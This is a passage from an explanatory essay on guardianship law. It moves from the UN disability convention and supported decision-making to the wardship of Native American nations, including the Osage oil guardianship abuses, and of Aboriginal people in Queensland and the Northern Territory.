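Lemmens based much of his dissent on the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Nations adopted in 2006. Under Article 12, states must recognise that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life" and must give them access to the support they need to exercise it. The article also requires safeguards to ensure that any measure respects the person's will and preferences, is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, lasts as short a time as possible, and is regularly reviewed by an independent body.

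Article 12 does not mention guardianship. Some governments ratified the convention on the understanding that it still allowed guardianship as a last resort. They can cite the article's safeguards, which require measures to be proportionate and short. That requirement makes most sense if some measures restrict the person.

The convention's committee disagrees, and in General Comment No. 1 it called on states to abolish substituted decision-making, meaning any system that removes a person's legal capacity and lets someone else appoint a decider who acts on the person's supposed best interests. The committee thinks offering support alongside guardianship is not enough, because guardianship would remain available whenever support seemed inconvenient. In a 2013 case from Hungary, it had already held that even an individually assessed voting ban is discrimination.

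The committee's comments carry authority but do not bind courts. The Strasbourg judges declined to follow them, citing the lack of agreement among European states. Lemmens replied that 45 of the 47 members of the Council of Europe had ratified the convention. Those ratifications are only limited evidence of agreement, because some states had attached reservations to the relevant articles and others had understood the convention to require less when they ratified it.

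### One helper and one bank transfer

The committee wants supported decision-making to replace guardianship. Suppose a 26-year-old woman with an intellectual disability has $4,000 in the bank and wants to lend $900 to a friend from work. She and her aunt have signed a supported decision-making agreement that covers money. Under it, the aunt can see bank statements, explain them and come to appointments, but she can't sign anything or move money.

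They go to the bank together. The aunt explains that the loan will leave $3,100 in the account, that $800 of that will go to rent next week, and that the friend may never repay the loan. She asks her niece to repeat this in her own words. The niece does, and adds that the friend lent her money last year. The aunt still thinks the loan is a mistake and tells her so. The niece signs the transfer, which is as valid as anyone else's.

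If the aunt were her guardian, the aunt would decide and the niece could only object. Under the agreement, the niece can ignore the advice or end the arrangement, but she can also lose the $900. Supporters of the approach regard this as a normal risk of adulthood, and they are right for a sum this size.

Bank clerks may be the greatest obstacle to supported decision-making. A clerk may worry that a customer doesn't understand a transfer and will later try to cancel it, and so ask for a guardian's signature. Texas, which in 2015 became the first state to pass a law on supported decision-making agreements, therefore protects people who rely on one in good faith. The idea has spread slowly elsewhere. The Center for American Progress reports that 84 per cent of American jurisdictions require courts to consider less restrictive alternatives before ordering guardianship, but that only about 22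 per cent mention supported decision-making by name, and that courts seldom use such alternatives.

The evidence that support works is encouraging but thin. In a Massachusetts pilot, evaluators from the Human Services Research Institute followed nine adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities who made decisions with helpers they had chosen. Participants reported gains in confidence, but they were volunteers who already had people they trusted, and the study had no comparison group of similar people under guardianship. Nine people are also too few to measure abuse. Even if one helper in ten stole, a group of nine helpers would include no thief about 39 per cent of the time. The pilot shows that some people can manage this way, but a court cannot use it to estimate how many of its wards could.

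### Four countries that changed the law

Peru, Colombia, Spain and Ireland have rewritten their laws around support, and each has kept some way for a court to act when a person cannot.

Peru ended guardianship for disabled adults by decree in 2018. A person may choose helpers before a notary or a judge, and a judge may appoint one for someone who cannot express any wishes. Under the decree, people in a coma still have restricted capacity unless they named a helper beforehand. Colombia followed in 2019 with a law that presumes every adult has legal capacity. A judge there may assign support to someone who cannot communicate. Support agreements last at most five years, so a helper cannot stay in place indefinitely by default.

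Ireland passed its law in 2015 but did not bring it into force until April 2023. The law replaced a wardship system from 1871 with three levels of help. An assistant explains and advises, a co-decision-maker decides jointly with the person, and a court-appointed representative decides alone, much like a guardian with limited powers. The act originally gave the courts three years to review and discharge every existing ward.

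Spain abolished guardianship of adults in September 2021 but kept the more flexible office of curator. A curator should normally assist the person and may represent them only in exceptional cases. Within days the Supreme Court applied the new law to a man with a hoarding disorder who had filled his home with rubbish and refused all help. The court imposed support on him anyway and authorised others to clean the flat, reasoning that his disorder kept him from seeing that he needed help. This support was very close to guardianship, because he had refused it and could not end it.

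Reading these laws is much easier than finding out how they work in daily life. A statute does not show whether a bank in Lima or Bogotá accepts a disabled woman's signature, or whether her court-appointed helper asks for her opinion. To judge the reforms properly, researchers would have to compare people's money, health and freedom before and after the change, and count the people who still have someone deciding for them under a new title.

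### Coma, psychosis and a bad helper

The strongest opposition to the committee has come from psychiatry. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that its reading of Article 12 could deprive people with severe mental illness of other rights, including the rights to health, liberty and even life. A man who believes that his doctors are poisoning him will refuse the drug that might end the belief. If nobody is allowed to override his refusal, he may remain ill for years, end up in prison or die.

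Coma is the easier problem. An unconscious woman cannot decide anything, however much support she gets, so the committee says others should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences, not on her best interests. That is good advice, but it is nearly the same as substituted judgment, which the uniform guardianship act already directs guardians to use. The two sides mostly disagree about what to call this approach and what to do for a patient who has left no evidence of what she wanted.

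Psychosis is harder because the patient does express a will. Tony Pereyra clearly did not want to take clozapine. Defenders of the committee reply that forced treatment drives people away from services they might otherwise accept, and that doctors are too quick to treat disagreement as a symptom. Both points are fair and are good reasons to try persuasion, a different drug or a trusted friend first, but they don't settle what to do when all of these have failed and the patient is in danger. Some defenders would let the state intervene in emergencies under rules that apply to everyone, disabled or not. Such rules would still have to identify whose refusal does not count, and it is difficult to do that without considering people's mental state.

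The third difficulty is a manipulative helper. If the aunt wanted the $900 herself, she could describe the loan in a way that made her niece refuse it, then ask for the money. A guardian has to file accounts, even if nobody reads them, but a helper without formal powers may leave no record. The convention requires safeguards against undue influence, and a law could provide some by naming a second person to check the account or by letting protective services end an agreement. The aunt also needs her niece's signature each time, which limits the harm. That protects someone who sometimes says no, but it would do little for M., whom the Spanish judge described as easily influenced.

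### Choosing the decider in advance

People who expect to lose capacity can avoid some of these problems by choosing, while they are well, who will decide for them. In England and Wales they do this with a lasting power of attorney. Suppose a woman appoints her two sons. One form covers her money and another covers her health and care, and the sons can use the second only once she can no longer make the decision in question. An independent person must certify that she understands each form and is not being pressured to sign it, and a public office must register it before anyone can use it. She can require her sons to act jointly on the sale of her house, or forbid them to sell it. She can cancel the arrangement while she still has capacity.

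She chose to give her sons their power, which makes it much easier to justify than a stranger's. Had the Maine electrician signed something similar before his memory failed, his daughter might never have needed to go to court. But staying out of court also removes most supervision. In the American study of elder abuse, most of the abusers with formal powers held a power of attorney. Choosing someone you trust is a good safeguard only if that person deserves the trust and continues to deserve it. A son who was honest when his mother was 70 may be deep in debt when she is 85, and tempted to take her money.

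An adult can also make some decisions in advance. English law lets her refuse a treatment ahead of time, and doctors must obey if the refusal is valid and covers the situation. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed. The Florida widow could have refused further operations in such a document, where the law allowed it.

A self-binding directive asks others to override a person's later refusal. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that her episodes begin with three nights without sleep and a burst of spending, and that by then she will insist she has never felt better. While she is well, she writes that if these signs appear, her doctors should admit her to hospital and give her the drug that worked last time, whatever she says then. Dutch law recognises these directives. They are often called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him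 to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

The directive partly answers both Freeman and the committee, since the doctors override the patient's refusal on her own instructions. But somebody still has to judge whether the signs have appeared, and three sleepless nights may be due to a new baby rather than illness. She may also have changed her mind for good reasons, perhaps because the drug damaged her kidneys, and a doctor who treats every refusal as a symptom will miss this. A careful directive therefore names who decides that it applies, limits how long treatment may last, and expires unless she renews it.

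All these documents require the person to have once been able to understand and sign them. M. may never have been able to, so she may never have had the chance to choose her own guardian or set the terms. The people around her have to work out what she wants from how she behaves now.

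## How did the United States make Native Americans its wards?

Under what is called group wardship, the United States made entire Native nations its wards without examining anybody, whereas the Spanish courts examined M. before they took away her vote. (The statutes and cases call these people "Indians", and some tribes still use the word.) In 1831 the Supreme Court only compared tribes to wards, but by 1903 it was letting Congress break a treaty on the ground that Congress was the tribes' guardian.

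### From a comparison to a power

In the late 1820s Georgia set out to abolish the Cherokee government and take its land, which the United States had guaranteed by treaty. The Cherokee Nation asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia, but the Court could hear the case only if the Cherokees were a foreign state. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall held that they were not. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and wrote that their relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian".

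Marshall compared the Cherokees to wards even though he accepted their lawyers' argument that they were a distinct political society "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself". His evidence was that they had accepted American protection and let Congress regulate their trade, as small countries have often done with large ones. He also based the ruling on the Constitution, which lists Indian tribes separately from foreign nations. Still, the result resembled guardianship in one respect, because the Cherokees had treaty rights but could not sue in the Supreme Court to enforce them.

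A year later, in a case that a missionary brought, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. The army still drove the Cherokees west in 1838, and thousands died.

In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court treated wardship as a source of federal power. Federal prosecutors had charged Kagama under an 1885 law with murdering another Indian on the Hoopa Valley Reservation in California. The law sent serious crimes between Indians to outside courts, although tribes had usually dealt with such crimes themselves. The Court looked for a clause in the Constitution that allowed Congress to pass this law. It decided that the clause on trade with the tribes did not cover murder, and it found no other clause that allowed the law.

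The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway, because the tribes were "wards of the nation". From the tribes' weakness, Justice Samuel Miller wrote, "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power". A guardian's duty ordinarily limits his power, but Miller derived the power from the duty and did not say what its limits were. He also admitted that the federal government's treatment of the tribes had largely caused their weakness. A court would not normally give a guardian more control over a ward because he had injured her.

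Miller's one good argument was that the people of the surrounding states were often the Indians' "deadliest enemies", and he was right that federal power could keep those states out.

### Lone Wolf's reservation

The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache tribes shared a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. Under an 1867 treaty, nobody could take any of the land they held in common unless three-quarters of their adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures on an agreement to give up most of this land for $2 million. The government's agent on the reservation certified that there were 562 adult men, which made 456 signatures enough. The Secretary of the Interior later checked a payment roll from early 1893 and found 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the agreement 23 signatures short.

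The tribes also said the interpreters had lied about the terms and promised them $2.50 an acre. The agreement paid about 93 cents an acre for the land suitable for farming or grazing. It also granted land to several outsiders, including the government's agent, though Congress later removed that provision.

A council of 571 men protested the agreement in 1899. Congress put it into effect the next year, as one section of a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued in June 1901 to stop the sale. The president opened the land to settlers that August, while his appeal was pending.

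In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to consider the alleged fraud or the missing signatures. It held that the treaty could not limit Congress's authority over "the care and protection of the Indians". In the Court's view, Congress had made "a mere change in the form of investment" of its wards' property, and judges had to presume that it had acted in good faith. If the tribes had been harmed, the Court said, they should seek a remedy from Congress.

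Telling the tribes to take their complaint about Congress to Congress was like telling the Florida widow to take her complaint about her guardian to the guardian. The tribes could not vote members of Congress out either, because Oklahoma was still a territory and had no voting member. The Court pointed out that Congress may also override treaties with foreign countries, but a foreign country can retaliate or refuse to sign the next treaty, and it keeps its land in the meantime.

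The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025) says Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90 per cent between 1887 and 1934. In 1955, when most of the men who had protested in 1899 must have been dead, a federal claims commission awarded the three tribes $2 million for land the government had taken illegally.

### When competence cost people their land

The Kiowa sale was part of a national policy called allotment. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the government divided reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family and less for everyone else. It held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell or mortgage the land and the state could not tax it. Then the owner received full title. The government sold the leftover land, which it called "surplus," to settlers.

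Many supporters of allotment believed that private farms would make Native people prosperous and independent. But in 1880 a minority of the House committee on Indian affairs wrote that the real aim of an allotment bill was to open the land to settlers.

The trust period resembled the guardianship of a child because it had a fixed end. The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior end it early for anyone he judged competent to manage their own affairs. As written, the act provided for a functional test followed by restoration of rights, which is what reformers of adult guardianship want today.

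Getting full title was a disaster for many owners. Suppose, using invented figures, that a widow in South Dakota has 160 acres and lives on $60 a year in rent from a rancher. She owes no tax on the land while it is in trust. Then an official declares her competent and gives her full title, and the county sends her a tax bill for $30. She borrows against the land to pay it, falls behind on the loan, and loses the land to the lender. She might understand every step and use good judgement, and still lose the land because she is short of cash.

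From 1915 the Interior Department sent competency commissions to the reservations to look for people it could release from wardship. At the Yankton reservation in 1916, officials held a ceremony for people receiving full title to their land. Each man shot an arrow, was told that it was his last and that he would now live as a white man, and took hold of a plough. Many people had not asked for full title, and some refused it. In 1917 the department began to release adults with less than half Indian ancestry more or less automatically, which replaced the inquiry into each person's competence with a status test based on ancestry.

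The wording of the tests shows that officials treated the white man as the normal adult. In a statute on Quapaw land, the U.S. Congress (1921) let the Secretary free an owner whom he found "as competent as the average white man to conduct his own business affairs", a standard that roughly half of all white men would have failed.

Native Americans owned about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. The government took around 60 million of the lost acres as surplus land, much of it without real consent. Most of the rest, about 27 million acres, belonged to individuals who sold or lost it after they received full title. The government used wardship to take the surplus land, and individual owners lost theirs after it stopped treating them as wards. In 1927 Congress let the Secretary of the Interior cancel titles that owners had never asked for, but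 only if they had not sold or mortgaged the land.

Some owners wanted to leave the trust, and needing an official's permission to sell a field was humiliating for a capable farmer. Allotment would have done much less harm if owners could have chosen when to leave the trust and had stayed exempt from land tax for some years afterwards.

### Oklahoma's county courts

The Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw, Creek and Seminole nations of eastern Oklahoma, known to officials as the Five Civilized Tribes, had their own allotment agreements. The U.S. Congress' *Act of May 27, 1908* (1908) lifted restrictions on the land of members with less than half Indian ancestry, including children, and put the property of all minors under the county probate courts, which handled wills and guardianships. A guardian could lease the land of a minor or an incompetent adult with a court order, but oil leases on restricted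 land still needed approval from the Secretary of the Interior.

Congress had thus put its wards under the control of the people the Supreme Court had called their deadliest enemies. Settlers elected the county judges, who appointed other settlers as guardians. A stranger could gain control of a Creek child's land because oil had made it valuable, even if both her parents were alive.

The Indian Rights Association, a mostly white advocacy group in Philadelphia, made the results public in *Oklahoma's poor rich Indians* (1924). According to the BA Sentinel, three investigators spent five weeks in Oklahoma in late 1923: Matthew Sniffen of the association, the lawyer Charles Fabens, and Zitkala-Sa, a Yankton Sioux writer also known as Gertrude Bonnin.

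Zitkala-Sa described the case of Ledcie Stechi, a Choctaw girl who had inherited twenty acres with oil under them. The court replaced her uncle as guardian with Jordan Whiteman, who owned a bank. He allowed the girl and her grandmother $15 a month in credit at a shop, and the old woman walked two and a half miles to use it. In 1922 he tried to sell ten of the acres for $2,000, though an appraiser had valued them at $90,000. Somebody blocked the sale, and the allowance rose to $200 a month, but they lived no better. When the girl came to town in April 1923, she weighed about 47 pounds and had malaria. She gained 11 pounds in five weeks of treatment. An official placed her in a school, Whiteman demanded her back, and she died in August.

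The grandmother suspected poison and asked for an examination of Ledcie's body, but Whiteman told her to bury it. Zitkala-Sa did not prove that anyone had murdered the child. But Ledcie had been starving while a banker managed her oil land, and that neglect was bad enough even if no one killed her. The grandmother was now the heir, and the court appointed a guardian for her over her objections.

Because of the report, the House of Representatives held hearings in November and December 1924. The hearing record, *Investigation of the administration of Indian affairs in the state of Oklahoma* (House Committee on Indian Affairs, 1924), is 500 pages long.

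### The Osage and their oil

After the government pushed the Osage out of Kansas, they bought a reservation in northern Oklahoma from the Cherokees. In 1906 Congress divided the surface of the land among them but left the oil and gas with the tribe as a whole. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received a headright, an equal share of the oil and gas income. The journalist Vincent Schilling writes that nobody could buy or sell a headright, so outsiders could get the money only by marrying an Osage or becoming a guardian.

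For about ten years the payments roughly covered what people needed to live on. Then oil production soared, and the Osage became some of the richest people in the world. Officials complained of extravagance, and some Osage did spend foolishly. Many white families who had struck oil also spent foolishly, but no one proposed limiting all such families to an allowance.

An Osage adult could apply to the Secretary of the Interior for a certificate of competency, which allowed him to sell all of his land except his homestead. The land he could sell became taxable. After 1921, how much of his oil money he received also depended on whether he had a certificate.

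Quarterly payments averaged about $3,350 for each headright in 1925. The table applies the rules of the 1921 act to that sum, ignoring taxes.

| Osage member with one headright | Due each quarter | Paid out | Left with the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a certificate | $3,350 | $3,350 | $0 |
| Adult without a certificate | $3,350 | $1,000 | $2,350 |
| Adult without a certificate, under a guardian | $3,350 | $1,000, to the guardian | $2,350 |
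| Child | $3,350 | $500, to a parent or guardian | $2,850 |

An adult without a certificate was therefore due $13,400 a year but received $4,000. Even $4,000 was a good income at the time, so most of these adults were not poor if the money reached them. But having to ask an official for the other $9,400, which was also theirs, was an insult.

The 1921 act also used a blood-quantum test, based on the proportion of a person's Indian ancestry. It lifted the remaining restrictions on selling land for adults with less than half Indian blood. The Secretary had four months to identify these adults, and his decision was final. Ancestry had no such formal role in the payments, but officials and judges took it into account. County judges appointed guardians almost automatically for full-blood Osage and seldom for those with mostly white ancestry.

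Full-blood members challenged the payment limits and lost in *Ne-Kah-Wah-She-Tun-Kah v. Fall* (1923). The appeals court quoted the Supreme Court's rule that only Congress decides when its guardianship ends, and added that granting citizenship does not end it.

### Who was supposed to hold the difference?

County courts appointed guardians for Osage people under a 1912 law that gave the courts power over the estates of orphans and incompetent adults. No clause of the 1921 act requires a guardian for anyone, and the act required the Secretary of the Interior to put whatever was left after a ward's $1,000 into government bonds or bank deposits for each member. Popular accounts often say instead that the act gave every "incompetent" Osage a guardian, who kept the remaining money. Schilling, for example, writes that Osage people had to prove their competence "or else be assigned a financial guardian".

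In practice guardians did receive more than $1,000, because the Interior Department misread the act. Under a badly drafted clause, "the income of such incompetents" goes to the guardian where an adult has one, and the department at first took this to mean all of the income. It then tried to make guardians invest the money in bonds or deposits, and Rosa Lasley's guardian refused. By early 1922 the department was withholding about $9,000 of her income, and he sued for it.

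In November 1924, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Work v. United States ex Rel. Lynn* that a guardian could receive at most $1,000 a quarter and that the Secretary had to invest the rest. The Court sided with the guardian on one point, holding that only the county court could tell him how to invest the money he did receive.

The popular story is therefore wrong about the law but partly right about the three years before this ruling. In 1925 Congress ordered guardians to return any money they still held from payments above the limits, which indicates that guardians had received such payments.

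The limit did not protect money that had already reached a guardian. In *Wright v. Lamb* (1924), Oklahoma's supreme court held that the limit bound only the Secretary. A guardian with a friendly judge could spend all of the ward's money that he held.

### How guardians took the money

Most guardians of the Osage were local businessmen, lawyers and ranchers, who could profit from their wards without obvious theft. According to Shortform, a site that summarises books, a guardian could buy goods for his ward from his own shop at inflated prices, take kickbacks from other shops and banks, or borrow money at a low rate and lend it to the ward at a high one. Modern guardians who hire their relatives face the same temptation, but Osage wards had far more money and even less protection.

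Zitkala-Sa went to a hearing in Osage County in November 1923. The ward was Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee woman who had inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband. She was supposed to receive $75 a week, or almost the full $1,000 a quarter. Instead, her guardian, L. T. Hill, gave her $1.50 or $2.50 at a time and called it a loan. He made her shop at his store, which sold her blankets with holes at full price.

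He had also bought her a Packard car with her money and charged her $2,750 for eight months of petrol. His father-in-law sold petrol. The judge approved the bill, which at 25 cents a gallon would have covered 11,000 gallons, enough to drive about 450 miles every day at ten miles to the gallon.

Roberts moved to another county to live with her parents. Hill took back the car, emptied her house, down to the kitchen stove, and advertised in the newspaper that nobody should give her credit. When Roberts's baby fell ill, Hill refused to send money. The only doctor she had found saw the notice and gave up the case. The baby died. Hill then telephoned to say he would arrange the funeral.

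Hill's lawyer at the hearing was the former judge who had appointed him guardian and approved the petrol bill. People in the county said the new judge owed his job to this lawyer. The court refused to admit the official record of Roberts's tribal enrolment, was told that she was crazy, and dismissed her case within half an hour.

Zitkala-Sa wondered whether Martha Roberts might really be insane, so she travelled to meet her, talked with her for hours and found her intelligent and sane. She also asked a local bank cashier about the family, and he spoke well of them. Zitkala-Sa was a campaigner and did not interview Hill, so some details of her account may be unfair to him. But she did more than the court had to find out whether Roberts needed a guardian.

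Nobody knows how much guardians took in total. The usual estimate is at least $8 million before 1925. Schilling attributes it to the Indian Rights Association's report, while Shortform attributes it to the government. Schilling's attribution is doubtful because the report's full title names the Five Civilized Tribes and not the Osage, although Roberts's case shows that the investigators did visit Osage County. The sum is believable. At $3,350 per headright, the whole tribe was due about $7.5 million a quarter, so guardians could have reached $8 million by taking a little more than three months' income over several years.

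### Murder for headrights

Besides the guardians who could drain a headright's income, relatives could profit by inheriting the headright. William Hale, a rich cattleman, encouraged his nephew Ernest Burkhart to marry an Osage woman, Mollie Kyle. Between 1921 and 1923, Mollie's sister Anna died of a gunshot wound, her mother died, possibly of poison, and a bomb killed her sister Rita, Rita's husband and a servant. With each death, more of the family's headrights were likely to pass to Mollie, and then to her husband and children if she died next.

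The US National Archives' *Records Pertaining to the Osage Indian Murders, Register of Guardians* lists Ernest Burkhart as guardian of the couple's children. He was officially responsible for protecting the children's money while he was helping to kill their mother's family.

About two dozen Osage had died in suspicious circumstances when the tribal council asked the federal government to investigate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Burkhart pleaded guilty in 1926 and Hale received a life sentence in 1929, but both men were later paroled. Investigators never solved many of the other deaths.

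Congress responded with *An Act To amend the Act of Congress of March 3, 1921* (1925). Nobody convicted of killing an Osage, or of having one killed, could inherit from the victim. Only heirs of Indian blood could inherit headrights from an Osage of half or more Indian blood, though this restriction did not apply to spouses in existing marriages. The Secretary had to approve new guardians, and both the court and the federal superintendent had to approve what guardians spent.

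These were sensible rules against theft and murder. The ban on outside heirs was the most important because it removed the motive, while the ban on killers inheriting worked only if they were caught. The act also gave the Osage back a little control. An adult without a certificate could receive his whole future income on request, unless the Secretary found after a hearing that he was wasting it, and the Secretary needed an adult's consent to invest their money.

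But the Secretary could still revoke the certificate of a spendthrift with more than half Indian blood, and not that of an equally spendthrift member with less. The U.S. Congress removed the phrases about blood from several of these provisions only in 1978, in an act on its list of amendments to the Osage laws. The U.S. Department of the Interior (1957) issued rules that still capped the quarterly allowance at $1,000. The department renumbered those rules in 1982, when $1,000 bought less than a fifth of what it had in 1921.

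The reform also did not end doubtful claims on Osage estates. A podcast transcript from BNN Bloomberg describes the estate of Wah-hu-sah-e, who died in 1930. Her executor approved a shop's claim for almost $17,800, but according to a letter in her file, her husband's estate had owed the money since his death in 1923.

The Osage kept legal title to their oil throughout, but this did not stop the thefts, because they could not spend their own money, choose who managed it or get a fair hearing when they complained.

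### Wards at the ballot box

In 1924 Congress granted citizenship to all Native Americans born in the United States. Four years later Peter Porter and Rudolph Johnson, two Pima men from the Gila River Reservation in Arizona, tried to register to vote, and the county recorder turned them away. Arizona's constitution denied the vote to anyone "under guardianship, non compos mentis, or insane". In *Porter v. Hall* (1928), the state supreme court ruled that this clause covered Indians living on reservations, because the federal courts had so often called them wards.

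No judge had found either man incapable in any way. Marshall had described tribes as nations whose relation to the United States resembled guardianship, but Arizona's court applied the word literally to two individuals. One judge dissented, arguing that the clause referred only to guardianships that a court had set up for a particular person.

His view prevailed twenty years later. In 1947, Frank Harrison, a Second World War veteran, and Harry Austin, who both lived on the Fort McDowell reservation, tried to register to vote. In *Harrison v. Laveen* (1948), the same court overruled its earlier decision and held that "under guardianship" applied only to people a court had individually placed under a guardian. This was the right reading, since the clause listed guardianship beside insanity. Many Native people in Arizona still could not vote, because the state kept a literacy test until Congress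 suspended such tests nationwide in 1970.

The 1948 ruling protected Native voters by separating them from people with court-appointed guardians, whom Arizona still bars from voting.

### Why tribes defend the trust

The federal government holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and individual Native Americans. Lawyers now speak of a trust relationship more often than of wardship, but the government still manages other people's property, and has often done so badly.

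Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Tribe in Montana, sued in 1996 on behalf of about 300,000 people whose grazing, timber and oil money the Interior Department was supposed to collect and pass on. The department could not say how much it had collected or whom it had paid. A judge held two cabinet secretaries in contempt for failing to produce records. Estimates of what the government owed ranged from a few hundred million dollars to tens of billions, but nobody could prove any of them because the records were missing.

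The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders, and the other $1.9 billion was for buying up tiny shares of allotted land. The shares were tiny because heirs had inherited most allotments jointly, without dividing the land. If each owner of a 160-acre plot leaves their share to four children, after four generations 256 people own the plot, each with a share equal to five-eighths of an acre. Most of them can do nothing with their share, and the government has to keep an account for each one.

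Tribes can enforce the trust only within narrow limits. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Navajo argued that an 1868 treaty required the United States to assess how much water their reservation needed and plan how to secure it. About a third of Navajo homes have no running water. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four because the treaty did not expressly impose such a duty. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in dissent that the government controlled the Navajo's water rights and the Navajo only wanted to know what it was holding for them. He had the better argument, because a guardian who controls a ward's property should at least have to tell the ward what that property is.

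According to EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, no court has overturned that decision either, but later rulings have set constitutional limits on what Congress may do with tribal property. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court refused to presume that Congress had acted in good faith when it took the Black Hills from the Sioux, and it upheld an award of compensation.

Despite this history, most tribes defend the trust, because the government tried abolishing it in the 1950s. In 1953 Congress resolved to free Native Americans from federal control and "to end their status as wards of the United States". Over the next decade or so, the government ended its relationship with more than a hundred tribes and bands. This policy, called termination, removed their land from trust and cut off federal health care, schooling and other services that many tribes regarded as payment for land they had already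 given up.

The Menominee of Wisconsin seemed ready for independence because they were among the more prosperous tribes, with a large forest and a sawmill. When termination took effect in 1961, their reservation became a county, which was soon the poorest in the state. The Menominee had to pay property tax on the forest, their hospital closed, and the company that now held the tribe's land sold lakeside plots to outsiders to raise money. Allottees whom officials had declared competent had faced the same trouble.

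The tribes that defend the trust want the federal government to keep its duties as trustee but give up a guardian's power over their decisions. Trust status keeps the land free of state tax and makes it hard for anyone to sell. Since 1975, tribes have also been able to run federal programmes themselves with federal money. The Menominee campaigned to undo termination, and Congress restored their status as a tribe in 1973. Their forest went back into trust, and they run the sawmill themselves.

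## How did other states treat whole peoples as wards, and what ended it?

Australia's governments also made whole peoples their wards, but had signed no treaties with them. Lone Wolf could at least ask a court to enforce the 1867 treaty, while Aboriginal people in Queensland depended on whatever protection the colony's parliament chose to give them.

### Queensland's protectors

Aboriginal people in Queensland needed protection in the 1890s. Settlers and police had killed many thousands of them, and some employers paid their Aboriginal workers in opium ash. The Queensland Parliament's *Aboriginals Protection and Restriction of the Sale of Opium Act, 1897* provided some protection. Employers had to get a permit and sign a witnessed agreement stating the wages. Outsiders who entered a reserve without a lawful excuse risked a £50 fine or three months in prison.

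The act also took away most of their freedom of movement. A minister could send almost any Aboriginal person to a reserve and keep them there, without a hearing or an appeal. People with lawful jobs were exempt, but a local official called a protector had to renew their work permits every year and could cancel one whenever he liked. If a stockman argued with his boss about pay, and the protector took the boss's side and cancelled the permit, the stockman lost both his job and his protection from removal. Regulations under the act could also let the protector jail him for up to 14 days for "gross insubordination", and the protector alone decided what counted as that offence.

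Parliament used ancestry and association to decide who came under the act. The act covered every Aboriginal inhabitant, and also people of mixed descent who lived with or regularly associated with Aboriginal people. Only people of mixed descent could get a certificate of exemption, so a man with two Aboriginal parents could not get one however well he managed his affairs.

An amendment in 1901 introduced controls on marriage and wages. An Aboriginal woman now needed a protector's written permission to marry a man who was not Aboriginal, and a protector could order employers to pay a worker's wages to him. He was supposed to spend the money for the worker's benefit. Find and Connect, a website on the history of children's institutions in Australia, describes girls in service who received only pocket money. The 1897 act had let protectors sue employers for unpaid wages, but this power was much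 less useful to workers once the protector held the money, because any claim for it would have been against the protector himself.

Cherbourg Memory's *The Queensland Aboriginal Protection and Restriction of the Sale of Opium Act*, an account from a former reserve, calls dispossession the law's main result, since officials removed people from land that settlers then owned. Aboriginal people were being murdered and sold opium, but the government could have prosecuted the murderers and dealers without confining their victims.

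### The Register of Wards

By the 1950s, Australia was embarrassed by its openly racially discriminatory laws. Paul Hasluck, the federal minister responsible for the Northern Territory, wanted to classify people by their need for care. Under his Welfare Ordinance of 1953, the Administrator, who headed the territory's government, could declare a person who needed special care a ward. He was to consider the person's manner of living, ability to manage their own affairs, social behaviour and personal associations. These criteria read almost like a functional test. The Director of Welfare, Harry Giese, said there could be no "assembly line" approach.

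Another clause made it a racial law after all. Douglas and Chesterman (2008), in *Creating a legal identity*, explain that the Administrator could not make a ward of anyone who had the right to vote, or of a voter's husband or wife. Hardly any Aboriginal people in the territory could vote, and nearly all other adults could, so the ordinance could single out Aboriginal people without mentioning them.

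The government could not apply the ordinance until it had a list of wards, which took more than four years to compile. Patrol officers crossed the territory collecting names, ages, tribes and family histories for what they called the "stud book". They were so short of staff that one complained that keeping babies alive mattered more than whether anyone had declared them wards. Officials did not properly assess each person. The Administrator's secretary suggested asking whether someone ate with a knife and fork, and Giese later recalled that officials had decided whom to leave off the list before the count began.

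The list came out in May 1957 with 15,711 names. It included every Aboriginal person officials knew of, except most people of mixed descent, whom they assumed to be assimilated already, and six people who had full citizenship rights.

According to Find and Connect's *Welfare Ordinance 1953, Northern Territory*, Giese became guardian of all the wards and trustee of their property. He could order them to live on a reserve or in an institution. In a working year of 2,000 hours, he would have had less than eight minutes for each ward, though he had a department to help him.

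Nobody was required to tell people that they had been declared wards. A ward could appeal, but Giese remembered no appeals. Even if an appeal succeeded, the Administrator could declare the person a ward again the next day.

### Albert Namatjira's exemption

Albert Namatjira, an Arrernte man from the Hermannsburg mission, west of Alice Springs, was famous throughout Australia for his watercolours of the desert. Officials had refused him a grazing lease and permission to build a house in Alice Springs. In 1957 they left him and his wife off the register of wards. WordDisk's *Welfare Ordinance 1953*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, says he had not wanted this exemption. He could now vote, buy alcohol and live in town, but his adult sons Enos and Keith were still wards.

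Giving alcohol to a ward was a crime. In October 1958 a magistrate found that Namatjira had supplied liquor to Henoch Raberaba, a ward and fellow painter, and sentenced him to six months with hard labour, the minimum for a first offence. On appeal, a judge with wider powers cut the sentence to three months.

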